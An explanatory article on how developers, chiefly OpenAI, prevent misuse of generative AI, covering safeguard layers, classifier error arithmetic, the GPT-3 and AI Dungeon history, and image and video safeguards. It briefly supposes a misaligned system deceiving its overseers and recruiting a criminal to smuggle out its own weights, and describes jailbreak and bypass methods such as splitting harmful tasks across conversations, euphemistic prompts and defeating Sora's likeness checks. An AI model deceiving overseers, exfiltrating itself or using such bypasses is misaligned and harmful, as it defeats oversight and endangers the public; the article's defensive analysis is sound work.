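# Preventing misuse of generative AI: what developers have learned from running systems in public

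## What misuse prevention involves and how long it has been practised

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Most requests are harmless, but some come from people who want to write scam messages, break into computers, make sexual images of others without consent, run propaganda accounts or build weapons. Misuse prevention means stopping these people, or at least slowing them down, without hindering other users. The developers who build and run the systems do most of this work. Their measures, called safeguards, include writing rules, checking identities, changing how they train the model (the program at the core of the system), running automatic filters, employing investigators and closing accounts.

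Developers test safeguards before release, but a test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Developers get the rest of their evidence from running systems in public, which OpenAI began to do with its large text models in June 2020.

### What counts as misuse

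In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind sort the dangers of AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. They define misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets its help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for instance by giving its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong, though the researchers use "know" very loosely. A mistake involves no bad intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise among many people, firms and systems with no single one at fault.

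Distinguishing misuse from mistakes is useful in practice because ordinary engineering tests deal fairly well with mistakes but less well with fraudsters, who look for ways around them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can be misused while doing exactly what its user wanted. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. A model that carries out instructions more faithfully will therefore malfunction less often and, other things being equal, be more useful to a criminal.

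*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) counts accidental as well as malicious uses as misuse, which suits a software team listing everything that could go wrong. A narrower definition works better for judging safeguards, because a person who means harm will reword a refused request and try again. Misuse here means a person using an AI system to cause harm or to break the developer's rules. It can overlap with misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

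In practice, misuse is harder to recognise than to define, because the wording of a request rarely reveals the user's intent. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about key weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. Either a civil servant or a terrorist could ask this. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Developers therefore also ask about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Any claim of uplift needs a stated baseline, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, and the amount of uplift varies with the user's skill, the model's reliability and the tools within reach.

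### Public access since 2020

According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI opened GPT-3, a text model, to outside developers and researchers in June 2020, beginning with a small private trial. Image generators such as DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. Later systems took in or produced more kinds of material, and then began to carry out long tasks on a computer.

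| Kind of system | Public access from | Experience by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text model offered to developers (GPT-3) | June 2020 | six and a half years |
| Image generators | 2022 | a little over four years |
| General chatbot (ChatGPT) | November 2022 | four years |
| Chatbots that accept images | 2023 | about three years |
| Video generators with sound | 2025 | under two years |
| Agents that research or act online over many steps | 2025 | under two years |
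| OpenAI general-purpose model with safeguards for high hacking ability | March 2026 | nine months |

The figure in the top row applies only to text, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, did not cover image input. The *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) covers the company's tool for multi-step internet research. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" cybersecurity capability, a level in the company's risk framework.

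Some of the older experience carries over. Developers can close accounts for making abusive videos in much the same way as for writing abusive text. But a filter trained on typed requests cannot judge a soundtrack, and it may pass every click in an hour-long agent session whose overall purpose is theft.

### One request and the safeguards around it

Suppose a person wants to grow a dangerous virus and asks a chatbot for help over several weeks. In one message, they ask how to order DNA so that the supplier's security screening misses it.

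Developers decide how a model should handle a type of request before any user makes it. The fullest public account of such a decision is the system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 product that browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. OpenAI divided biological requests into weaponisation, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use. Evading DNA screening counts as weaponisation, which the company considers unlikely to have any legitimate use, so the model should always refuse. Help with modifying or propagating a self-replicating agent is high-risk dual use because vaccine researchers need it too, and the model should not give detailed, actionable assistance with it. General scientific explanation is low-risk dual use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety test its policies with difficult prompts,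 according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The people who write usage rules can consider a whole field, including harms that nobody has yet attempted, but they know nothing about the particular user.

Access checks supply a little of that knowledge from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, recommends that users log in and adds that a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. It also recommends a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person without disrupting a whole organisation's access. Checks can also loosen restrictions. Anthropic lets some users work without certain automatic filters after its staff have examined the legitimacy of their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. OpenAI planned something similar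 for biodefence and life-science customers, who would get detailed answers on dual-use topics but still no help with the DNA order.

The developer can also guard against misuse much earlier, by filtering the data from which the model learns. OpenAI used classifiers (automated systems that sort material into categories such as allowed and prohibited) and a word list to remove some erotic text from GPT-4's training data. Filtering is also relevant to biology, since a model trained on virology papers may give better help with harmful work. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that it is costly and error-prone at the scale of modern datasets. Filtering limits what the model can do, so clever wording cannot draw out a fact the model never learned, although an agent with web access may look it up.

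If a model does have the knowledge, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI paid people to write and rank answers, then adjusted the model towards the answers they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also used a second copy of GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric. This grader rewarded refusals of harmful requests, and it also rewarded answers to requests known to be safe, because an earlier version of the model had refused too many innocent questions. GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but OpenAI still described its safeguards as limited and, in some cases, brittle. A model can consider the whole conversation and give a partial answer where a filter could only block. But the same training affects every user, and it fails against many jailbreaks, which are ways of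 prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. One common jailbreak splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asks for each in a separate conversation.

Separate classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier identifies passages about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigns those passages to OpenAI's categories. Together they check all user messages, calls to outside tools and final outputs. Checking outputs can stop a dangerous answer even when the question looked innocent, and checking tool calls can catch an action that never appears in the reply. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also belong to this layer. A flag does not always lead to a refusal. Anthropic may add instructions that steer the model's response, and OpenAI may send the request to a less capable model, according to a company statement quoted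 by SC Media, a cybersecurity publication.

The figures for ChatGPT agent allow a rough estimate of how well these layers work together. OpenAI tested the model with prompts from red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses, using red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Training alone produced a safe answer to 87.9% of their hardest prompts, leaving about 12% for the classifiers to catch. The fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology content in its test, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own, so together they would catch about 80%. If the layers failed independently, some 2.4% of those prompts would get a dangerous answer through. The true share is probably higher if wording that gets past one language model also gets past another, as it may well do, but OpenAI also filled the monitor's test with hard cases, which probably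 makes the estimate too high. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as several *independent* safeguards, but independence is difficult to achieve. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that got past some of the layers, but none that got past all of them. It warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure.

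All of this happens within seconds. Later review uses stored conversations and can connect activity that the real-time checks handle separately. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated propaganda operation whose separate posts look ordinary. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its human reviewers read flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. Investigators can also compare accounts with outside evidence such as posts on hacker forums. Later review comes too late to stop a single fraudulent letter, but the delay may not matter much for the person with the virus. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that such a person would have to question the system persistently for weeks or months, which gives reviewers time.

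Reviewers' findings can lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI also closes the user's other accounts, and it notifies the police when it judges a threat to others imminent and credible. Unlike blocking an answer, which stops only one attempt, acting on an account affects the person behind the attempts. The user can then appeal, which is their first chance to explain what they were doing.

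Nearly all misuse prevention after the training stage depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that this makes safeguards far easier for users to remove and monitoring harder, and that no one can recall the copies.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Four measures describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The flag rate is the share of all traffic it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

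Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. Its classifier appears highly accurate, with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |

The classifier raises about 595 flags, a flag rate of 0.06%, and only 95 of them are right. Its precision is about 16%. In general, with a harmful share *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

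precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, false positives from harmless traffic make up most of the denominator. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 28%. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common, the same classifier would reach 66% precision. A developer that banned every flagged user in the original case would be wrong about five times in six, which is a good reason to have a person review flags before any ban, or to start with a mild response.

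The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents taken over by an attacker, a problem related to misuse by the agent's own user. When attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts were true. The detector flagged 11.8% of benign cases but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases chosen to be difficult.

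Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) reported a similar spread in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their monitor for hacking caught 93.1% of harmful passages in a test set and flagged 5.44% of the set's harmless sessions. At the same setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of that rate. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what traffic it was measured on.

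Whether the rate applies to a message or a session also matters, because each further step is another chance for a false alarm. If the invented classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 100 exchanges has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag. A threshold that suits short chats could therefore interrupt many long agent tasks.

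Developers can choose whether a classifier is more likely to block safe requests or to miss dangerous ones. OpenAI set ChatGPT agent's classifiers for high recall and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses. In its test, the reasoning monitor had a precision of 64.7%, so roughly one in three of its flags was wrong. Precision could be lower in live traffic because dangerous requests are rarer there, or higher because the harmless ones are mostly easier to recognise.

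The invented case also assumes a true count of the harmful exchanges, which no developer has, because the ones a classifier misses in live traffic go unflagged. Developers therefore estimate recall on test sets or by searching samples of old conversations, and both methods depend on someone recognising the harm. The flag rate is easy to calculate from the logs, but it rises both when a classifier catches more abuse and when it wrongly flags more innocent people.

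## The GPT-3 service, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 takes a piece of text and continues it. If a user types a few questions with their answers and then a new question, the model will usually answer in the same style. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to other companies rather than offering the model to the general public. Its API (application programming interface) let those companies' software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI therefore knew little about the people typing, who were often the companies' customers. Its early safeguards dealt mostly with the companies.

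OpenAI (2020) gave misuse as one of its reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the weights, along with the need for revenue and the high cost of running such a large model. It had worried that people would use its predecessor, GPT-2, for disinformation. With an API, OpenAI could cut off a customer whose product turned out to be harmful.

### Checking customers before launch

The private trial began on 11 June 2020. Early members included the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. A product had to pass a "production review" before a customer could offer it to the public. OpenAI asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also asked how open-ended the application was, because it considered products that generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially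 easy to misuse.

OpenAI approved narrow products more readily. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for programmers, describes an app that could answer questions only from a prepared file, and concludes that OpenAI's guidelines put it in the "almost-always approvable" category. OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

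On a review form it has since retired, OpenAI asked customers for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Customers had to state the longest input and output their product allowed. They also described their safeguards, such as filters, human checks and rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can make in a given period). A separate quota capped each customer's total usage. OpenAI usually replied within two working days. Its reviewers saw how a product handled a bad input chosen by the customer, but learned little about what other users would type.

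The length limits could be tight. In the OpenAI forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted a rule under which OpenAI sometimes approved summarising tools that took in at most 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a paragraph. After some discussion, the developer concluded that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable. If so, the rule did not limit the total amount of text a tool could summarise.

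More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading one day's output at 250 words a minute would take about 37,500 people eight hours each. OpenAI still reviewed every application before launch, but at that volume it could check the output only with software or by reading samples. Its content filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and OpenAI set it cautiously, accepting more false positives.

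### AI Dungeon

OpenAI's marketing materials used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude, as an example of what its technology could do. Players typed what their character did, and the model wrote what happened next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on an older OpenAI model and added GPT-3 in July 2020. By spring 2021 the game had more than 20,000 players a day. Although the game was very open-ended, OpenAI let Latitude operate without the content filters it required of most customers, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

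In April 2021, OpenAI discovered through a new monitoring system that some players were getting AI Dungeon to write sexual stories about children, and it asked Latitude, the game's developer, to act immediately. But Latitude wrote in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, that it had learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and had approached OpenAI. Players had noticed in the game's first months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and Latitude had already banned some people for generating such material.

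Latitude says it then had to either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or build its own in a very short time. It chose to build its own. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* dates the first test to 26 April 2021, a day before Latitude told players about it.

The filter flagged harmless text, including the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that it blocked scenes in which one player's character, a mother, hugged her children goodbye. The filter also flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after the player used a swear word. Other players posted scenes that it should have caught but missed. Neither company published a false-positive rate or an estimate of recall.

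Filtering was hard partly because much of the permitted material resembled the prohibited material. A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April, analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained sexually explicit words. Latitude allowed sexual stories about adults, so this figure does not measure child abuse content. The filter had to find the prohibited stories among tens of thousands of permitted sexual ones, any of which might mention a child or a number in passing.

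Ordinary players suffered from the errors. The first version of the system banned people automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some bans were mistakes. Its staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged and, if a flag looked correct, might read the player's other stories. One player told Vice that the game had given him a safe place to explore fantasies he could not share with his wife. Another had used it to work through experiences of child sexual assault. Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021.

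Some of the banned players had not asked for the offending text. Latitude had trained the model further for the game, and players found unsafe material in the data it used. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI had trained the underlying model on unsafe data too. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, recalled in an essay republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard* that users started some of the sexual scenes and the AI started others. Only the scenes that users sought were misuse. Banning players does not prevent the others, so developers also need better training data.

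The game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within weeks. More than 6,000 people joined the chat server of NovelAI, a planned rival that would use an openly published model outside OpenAI's control. Joining a chat server is easy, so this number does not show how many players switched. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude also began sending requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to its own models instead of blocking them. Latitude's own rules still applied, and the replies came more slowly, but players whom OpenAI's filter had wrongly stopped could carry on. OpenAI's filter could therefore keep a request away from GPT-3 without preventing another model from answering it.

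After what Adler described as months of debate, OpenAI banned all erotic uses. OpenAI (2021) included the ban in its 18 November announcement that developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, without a waiting list. It said its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use" of adult content. Adler added that some users formed intense emotional attachments to chatbots. The ban was blunt, but it meant OpenAI did not have to separate harmful from acceptable adult content, which Latitude's filter had failed to do.

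### The March 2022 review

In March 2022, after running the service for 21 months, OpenAI published a review of what it had learned. It had expected people to use GPT-3 for misleading political content and Codex, its model for writing computer code, for malware, so it first designed its guidelines and detection systems around those risks. OpenAI reported that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" with a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected. It admitted that it had acted more slowly where it had no clear policy.

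The same early focus on propaganda led OpenAI to cap the length of text that GPT-3 could generate, because people had written long misleading articles by hand in past influence operations. OpenAI then ran a pilot study of longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can make misleading content look popular. This is plausible, and a determined user could assemble a long article from several short outputs anyway. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the pilot or the number of violations, and customers in a small trial may behave better than the public.

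OpenAI also found that published academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although real users mostly ask a model to write something. Others left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found was correlated with misuse. A model could do well on these tests and still write advertisements for fake medicine. OpenAI built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter the training data of later models. It conceded that it had not filtered GPT-3's data as aggressively as it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project.

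These findings come from OpenAI's review of its own work, and Adler was one of the eight authors. OpenAI reported several failings, which makes the account more credible, but it did not discuss AI Dungeon by name. It also gave no full count of incidents, no breakdown by type and no estimate of what it had missed. Comparing the "hundreds of actors" with the tens of thousands of developers on the platform does not give a reliable rate of abuse, because OpenAI did not say whether an actor was a developer or one of the many people using a developer's product.

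The review is better evidence of the kinds of misuse than of how common each was. A single case is enough to show that people used GPT-3 for racist role-play. But the cases OpenAI caught cannot show that spam was more common than propaganda, because an advertisement for a miracle cure is easy to recognise from its text, while a propaganda post may look like an ordinary opinion. OpenAI said that year that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. Investigators later found influence operations using its models.

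### From approving products to blocking individuals

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations, *Best practices for deploying language models*, which still listed approval of applications before launch as one way to enforce usage rules. That October, OpenAI stopped making customers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction", according to a developer who quoted the notice in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

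The following March, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* credited the change to better automated monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported that, according to OpenAI, the "overwhelming majority" of apps had passed the review. The high pass rate may mean that the review caught little, or that customers dropped risky ideas or added safeguards because they knew a review was coming. OpenAI did not publish rates of misuse before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether monitoring worked better.

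OpenAI's 2026 developer documentation recommends scrambled identifiers for end users. These replaced an older "user" field with the same purpose, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, but OpenAI now sets out specific consequences for the person behind an identifier. Software usually displays a model's answer while the model is still writing it. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold the answer back while it runs more checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees none of it. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, but the customer's other users can keep using the service.

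If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If this continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off all of the customer's access to the model.

If OpenAI had had this system in 2021, it could have blocked the AI Dungeon players who were seeking abuse stories, with less need to put the whole game at risk. The system would not have stopped the model from introducing such scenes unprompted, and mistakes could have been even harder to correct, because OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier. A blocked person may also return under a new account unless the customer prevents it, and customers do not have to send identifiers at all. The harms also differ between the two periods. In 2022 OpenAI described spam and role-play, while as of 2026 it says it may restrict identifiers over suspicious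 biological or chemical activity.

Parts of the older approach survive. OpenAI still advises customers to limit output length to reduce misuse, despite the result of its own pilot, and does not explain why. OpenAI has also brought back prior approval for one type of business. Since 20 November 2026, companies have needed its permission to give others direct access to its models, but not to use a model to power features of their own product.

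## OpenAI's image and video generators, from DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT Images 2.5

In April 2022, a month after publishing its review of GPT-3, OpenAI let a small group of trusted users try DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. DALL·E 3 followed in 2023, the video generator Sora in December 2024, and an image generator built into the GPT-4o chat model in March 2025. Sora 2, which makes video with sound, came out in September 2025, and ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 came out in 2026. OpenAI reused many of its text safeguards in these products but had to add others, because checking the wording of a request misses many of the problems an image can have.

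### What a text filter misses

Harmless words can produce a prohibited image. In its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for "red liquid" instead of blood. Banning the phrase would be a poor solution, since it would also block people who use it to describe soup or paint.

Uploaded photographs make this harder. "Put her in a bikini" is an ordinary request about a cartoon character but an abusive one about a classmate. Users of xAI's Grok made abusive requests of this kind on a large scale from December 2025. The photograph and the words may each be harmless alone, so a filter that checks them separately would pass both. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes another route. Testers of the first Sora took the most worrying video they had made, used it as the starting point for the next, and repeated this until they had a video that no single prompt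 could have produced.

A filter can't detect from an image whether the person shown gave consent. A picture of an actor who agreed to appear in an advertisement can look much like a woman's holiday photo that her former partner uploaded.

Video adds motion, so a clip can be violent even if each frame looks harmless. It may also add speech. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four video generators for *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. All four complied with a prompt for a cartoon child inviting the viewer to "come and watch people dye". The written line is about colouring cloth, but when spoken it alludes to a website that hosts videos of murders. Another prompt was for a child wearing a shirt that praised 764, a network that exploits children. The prompt did not mention sound, but Sora 2 added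 a speech in which the child called 764 "the best number ever".

Other harm depends on what the user does with the file. OpenAI's example is a protest scene, which is legitimate in a film but becomes disinformation if someone posts it as today's news. The company thinks preventing every such case is neither practical nor advisable.

### Filtering the training data and the request

OpenAI's earliest safeguard is to filter the data before training a model. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from a collection of hundreds of millions. Staff trained a classifier on a few hundred examples, had people label the images it was likely to get wrong, and trained it again. They set it to remove nearly all the bad images, even if many good ones went too, because adding data later would be easier than making a model forget what it had learned.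 The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those images broke no rule.

The filter also changed how the model depicted people. It reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, possibly because the training images showed women in more sexualised settings. A test model trained on filtered data drew chief executives almost exclusively as men. OpenAI then gave more weight in training to the kinds of image the filter had made rarer, which reduced both changes in word frequency to about 1%. For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images, which left more for later checks to catch.

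Those checks begin when the user sends a request. The chat model can refuse it, and classifiers and lists of banned words can block it. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, removing the names of public figures. OpenAI uses software from the child-protection group Thorn to compare uploaded images with known child abuse images, and a classifier to look for previously unknown ones. Since the first Sora, it has also given a language model the upload and the prompt together, so that the model can recognise a harmful combination. This check is slower, but it suits video because users already expect to wait for the result.

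Each additional check can also block legitimate requests. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4o's image generator in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), using thousands of conversations in which outside testers tried to get around the safeguards. With filters on prompts and finished images alone, the system produced prohibited output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, prohibited output fell to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, adding the chat model's refusals had little effect on either rate, with wrong refusals rising from 0.4% to 0.7%.

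### Examining the finished image

When OpenAI built a classifier for "racy" images in DALL·E 3, it learned that unsafe prompts sometimes produce safe images. Staff had first labelled the training images according to whether the prompt looked unsafe, so some safe images were labelled unsafe. These errors made the classifier worse, and staff corrected them with the help of a Microsoft image-analysis service.

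The classifier also missed images in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI pasted racy pictures onto harmless ones, covering a fifth of each, to train it to detect such areas anywhere in an image. It also pasted harmless pictures onto other harmless ones, so that the classifier would not learn to flag pasting itself. Finally, OpenAI ran the classifier on three sections of each image instead of only the centre. On 64 difficult images, the number caught rose from one (1.6%) to 50 (78.1%).

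GPT-4o's image generator added a more flexible check, a monitor model that takes in both text and images and reasons about OpenAI's written policies. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test on 685 prohibited images, of which a check on the prompt would have caught 529 and the monitor 598. Together they would have caught 658, including 129 that the prompt check alone would have missed. They would have missed about 20 images instead of 27 if their failures were independent, so they are only slightly prone to missing the same images.

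The monitor also checks for dangerous information, because an image can contain written instructions. A bioweapons expert judged that a few images from ChatGPT Images 2.0, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI now applies a version of its biological rules to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs.

### Real people and children

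In a trial of an early DALL·E 3, public figures appeared in about 3,500 images from more than 100,000 requests, sometimes when the user had not named anyone. OpenAI responded by trying to block all images of public figures. It relaxed this rule for GPT-4o in March 2025 to allow satire and educational uses. Users could depict adult public figures who had not opted out, but not in certain kinds of images, such as erotic or hateful ones.

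OpenAI was stricter with video. At first only some Sora users could upload pictures of people, and Sora 2 launched with a block on generating videos of public figures from text prompts. OpenAI explained in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that it had tightened its policies because Sora's output was more realistic and included motion and audio.

Enforcing the rules for children requires software to estimate age from appearance. GPT-4o's image generator launched with a ban on editing realistic photographs of children, and Sora rejected such photographs as starting points for video. OpenAI tested Sora's age classifier on nearly 5,000 images. It correctly identified 1,555 of 1,589 images of realistic children and wrongly flagged 366 other images, of which 323 showed cartoons or other fictional children, which OpenAI allowed in non-sexual scenes. Only 36 showed realistic adults, but OpenAI acknowledged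 that such classifiers may systematically underestimate age in some racial groups. For GPT-4o, OpenAI treated people as children when their age was in doubt.

### Consent and sound in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 by invitation on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing its videos. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameos, later renamed characters. Users who opted in uploaded their own face and voice and chose who else could use them. They could see every video made with their likeness, including other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time.

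This works only if the person who creates a cameo is the person shown in it. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, told TIME that it got past the safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours. It used public footage of executives and entertainers and succeeded with everyone it tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system", while Reality Defender's chief executive said that "any smart 10th grader" could find the tools. Reality Defender benefits from alarm about deepfakes, but its perfect success rate suggests a real weakness in the safeguards.

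Celebrities also appeared without having opted in. OpenAI apologised after users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston and of dead performers such as Michael Jackson, according to *OpenAI Partners with Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA to Strengthen Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI then committed to requiring explicit consent for voices and likenesses. Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethicist quoted in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, thought OpenAI should have had restrictions from the start instead of a "trial and error by firehose approach".

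By March 2026, OpenAI also let users make videos from photos of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented. An attestation makes it easier to hold a user responsible, but it does not verify consent. OpenAI partly made up for this by restricting these videos more tightly than those made with characters.

OpenAI checked the videos themselves by running classifiers on frames, written descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the audio. For the first Sora, it had examined two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content, so it could miss a very brief image. A transcript can reveal a threat that the prompt disguised, but it does not record tone or whose voice it is. OpenAI also tried to block music that imitated living artists, but conceded that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

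### Provenance data

Provenance data shows where a file came from, which can help people recognise a deceptive video but does not stop anyone making one. OpenAI attaches a signed record in an industry format called C2PA, and it put a moving "Sora" watermark on videos that users downloaded. It also kept internal search tools for tracing a video or its sound back to Sora. ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

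Visible marks annoy legitimate users as well. After artists said that watermarks got in the way of their work, OpenAI let paying users of the first Sora download videos without them. Sora 2's watermark was easy to remove. In a test for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*) removed it with a free online tool in about four minutes, leaving only some blurring. The signed record works only if viewers check for it, which The Verge noted means uploading the file to a special website or installing a browser extension.

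Many people might instead ask a chatbot whether a video is real. When NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the chatbots failed to identify 78% to 95% of Sora videos without watermarks, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

Even an intact watermark may not stop viewers from believing a fake video. In October 2025, three fake videos of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views with the Sora watermark still on them, and many viewers seemed to believe they were real.

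### Safety results in three system cards

OpenAI tested Sora 2, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 in different ways. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, which reasons and uses tools before generating an image. ChatGPT Images 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare.

| System | Test set | What OpenAI counted | Violations caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Thousands of hard prompts from red-teaming | Prohibited videos blocked and harmless ones let through, in six categories | 95.1% to 99.7% | 0.9% to 5.4% |
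| Images 2.0, standard (April 2026) | 3,112 images from hard prompts, 685 of them prohibited | Prohibited images caught by the prompt check or the image monitor | 96.1% | Not published |
| Images 2.0, thinking (April 2026) | 6,944 images from repeated runs of the same prompts, 464 prohibited | As above | 87.5% | Not published |
| Images 2.5, Sunburst (September 2026) | A fixed set of hard prompts, number not published | Whether each prompt led to a safe image, a block or a prohibited image | Not published; at most about 95% (21.9% of prompts blocked, 1.09% led to a prohibited image) | Not published |
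| Images 2.5, Flare (September 2026) | As above | As above | Not published; at most about 93% (19.2% blocked, 1.41% led to a prohibited image) | Not published |

The upper limits for Images 2.5 assume that every blocked prompt would have produced a prohibited image. If some would have produced safe ones, the true shares are lower.

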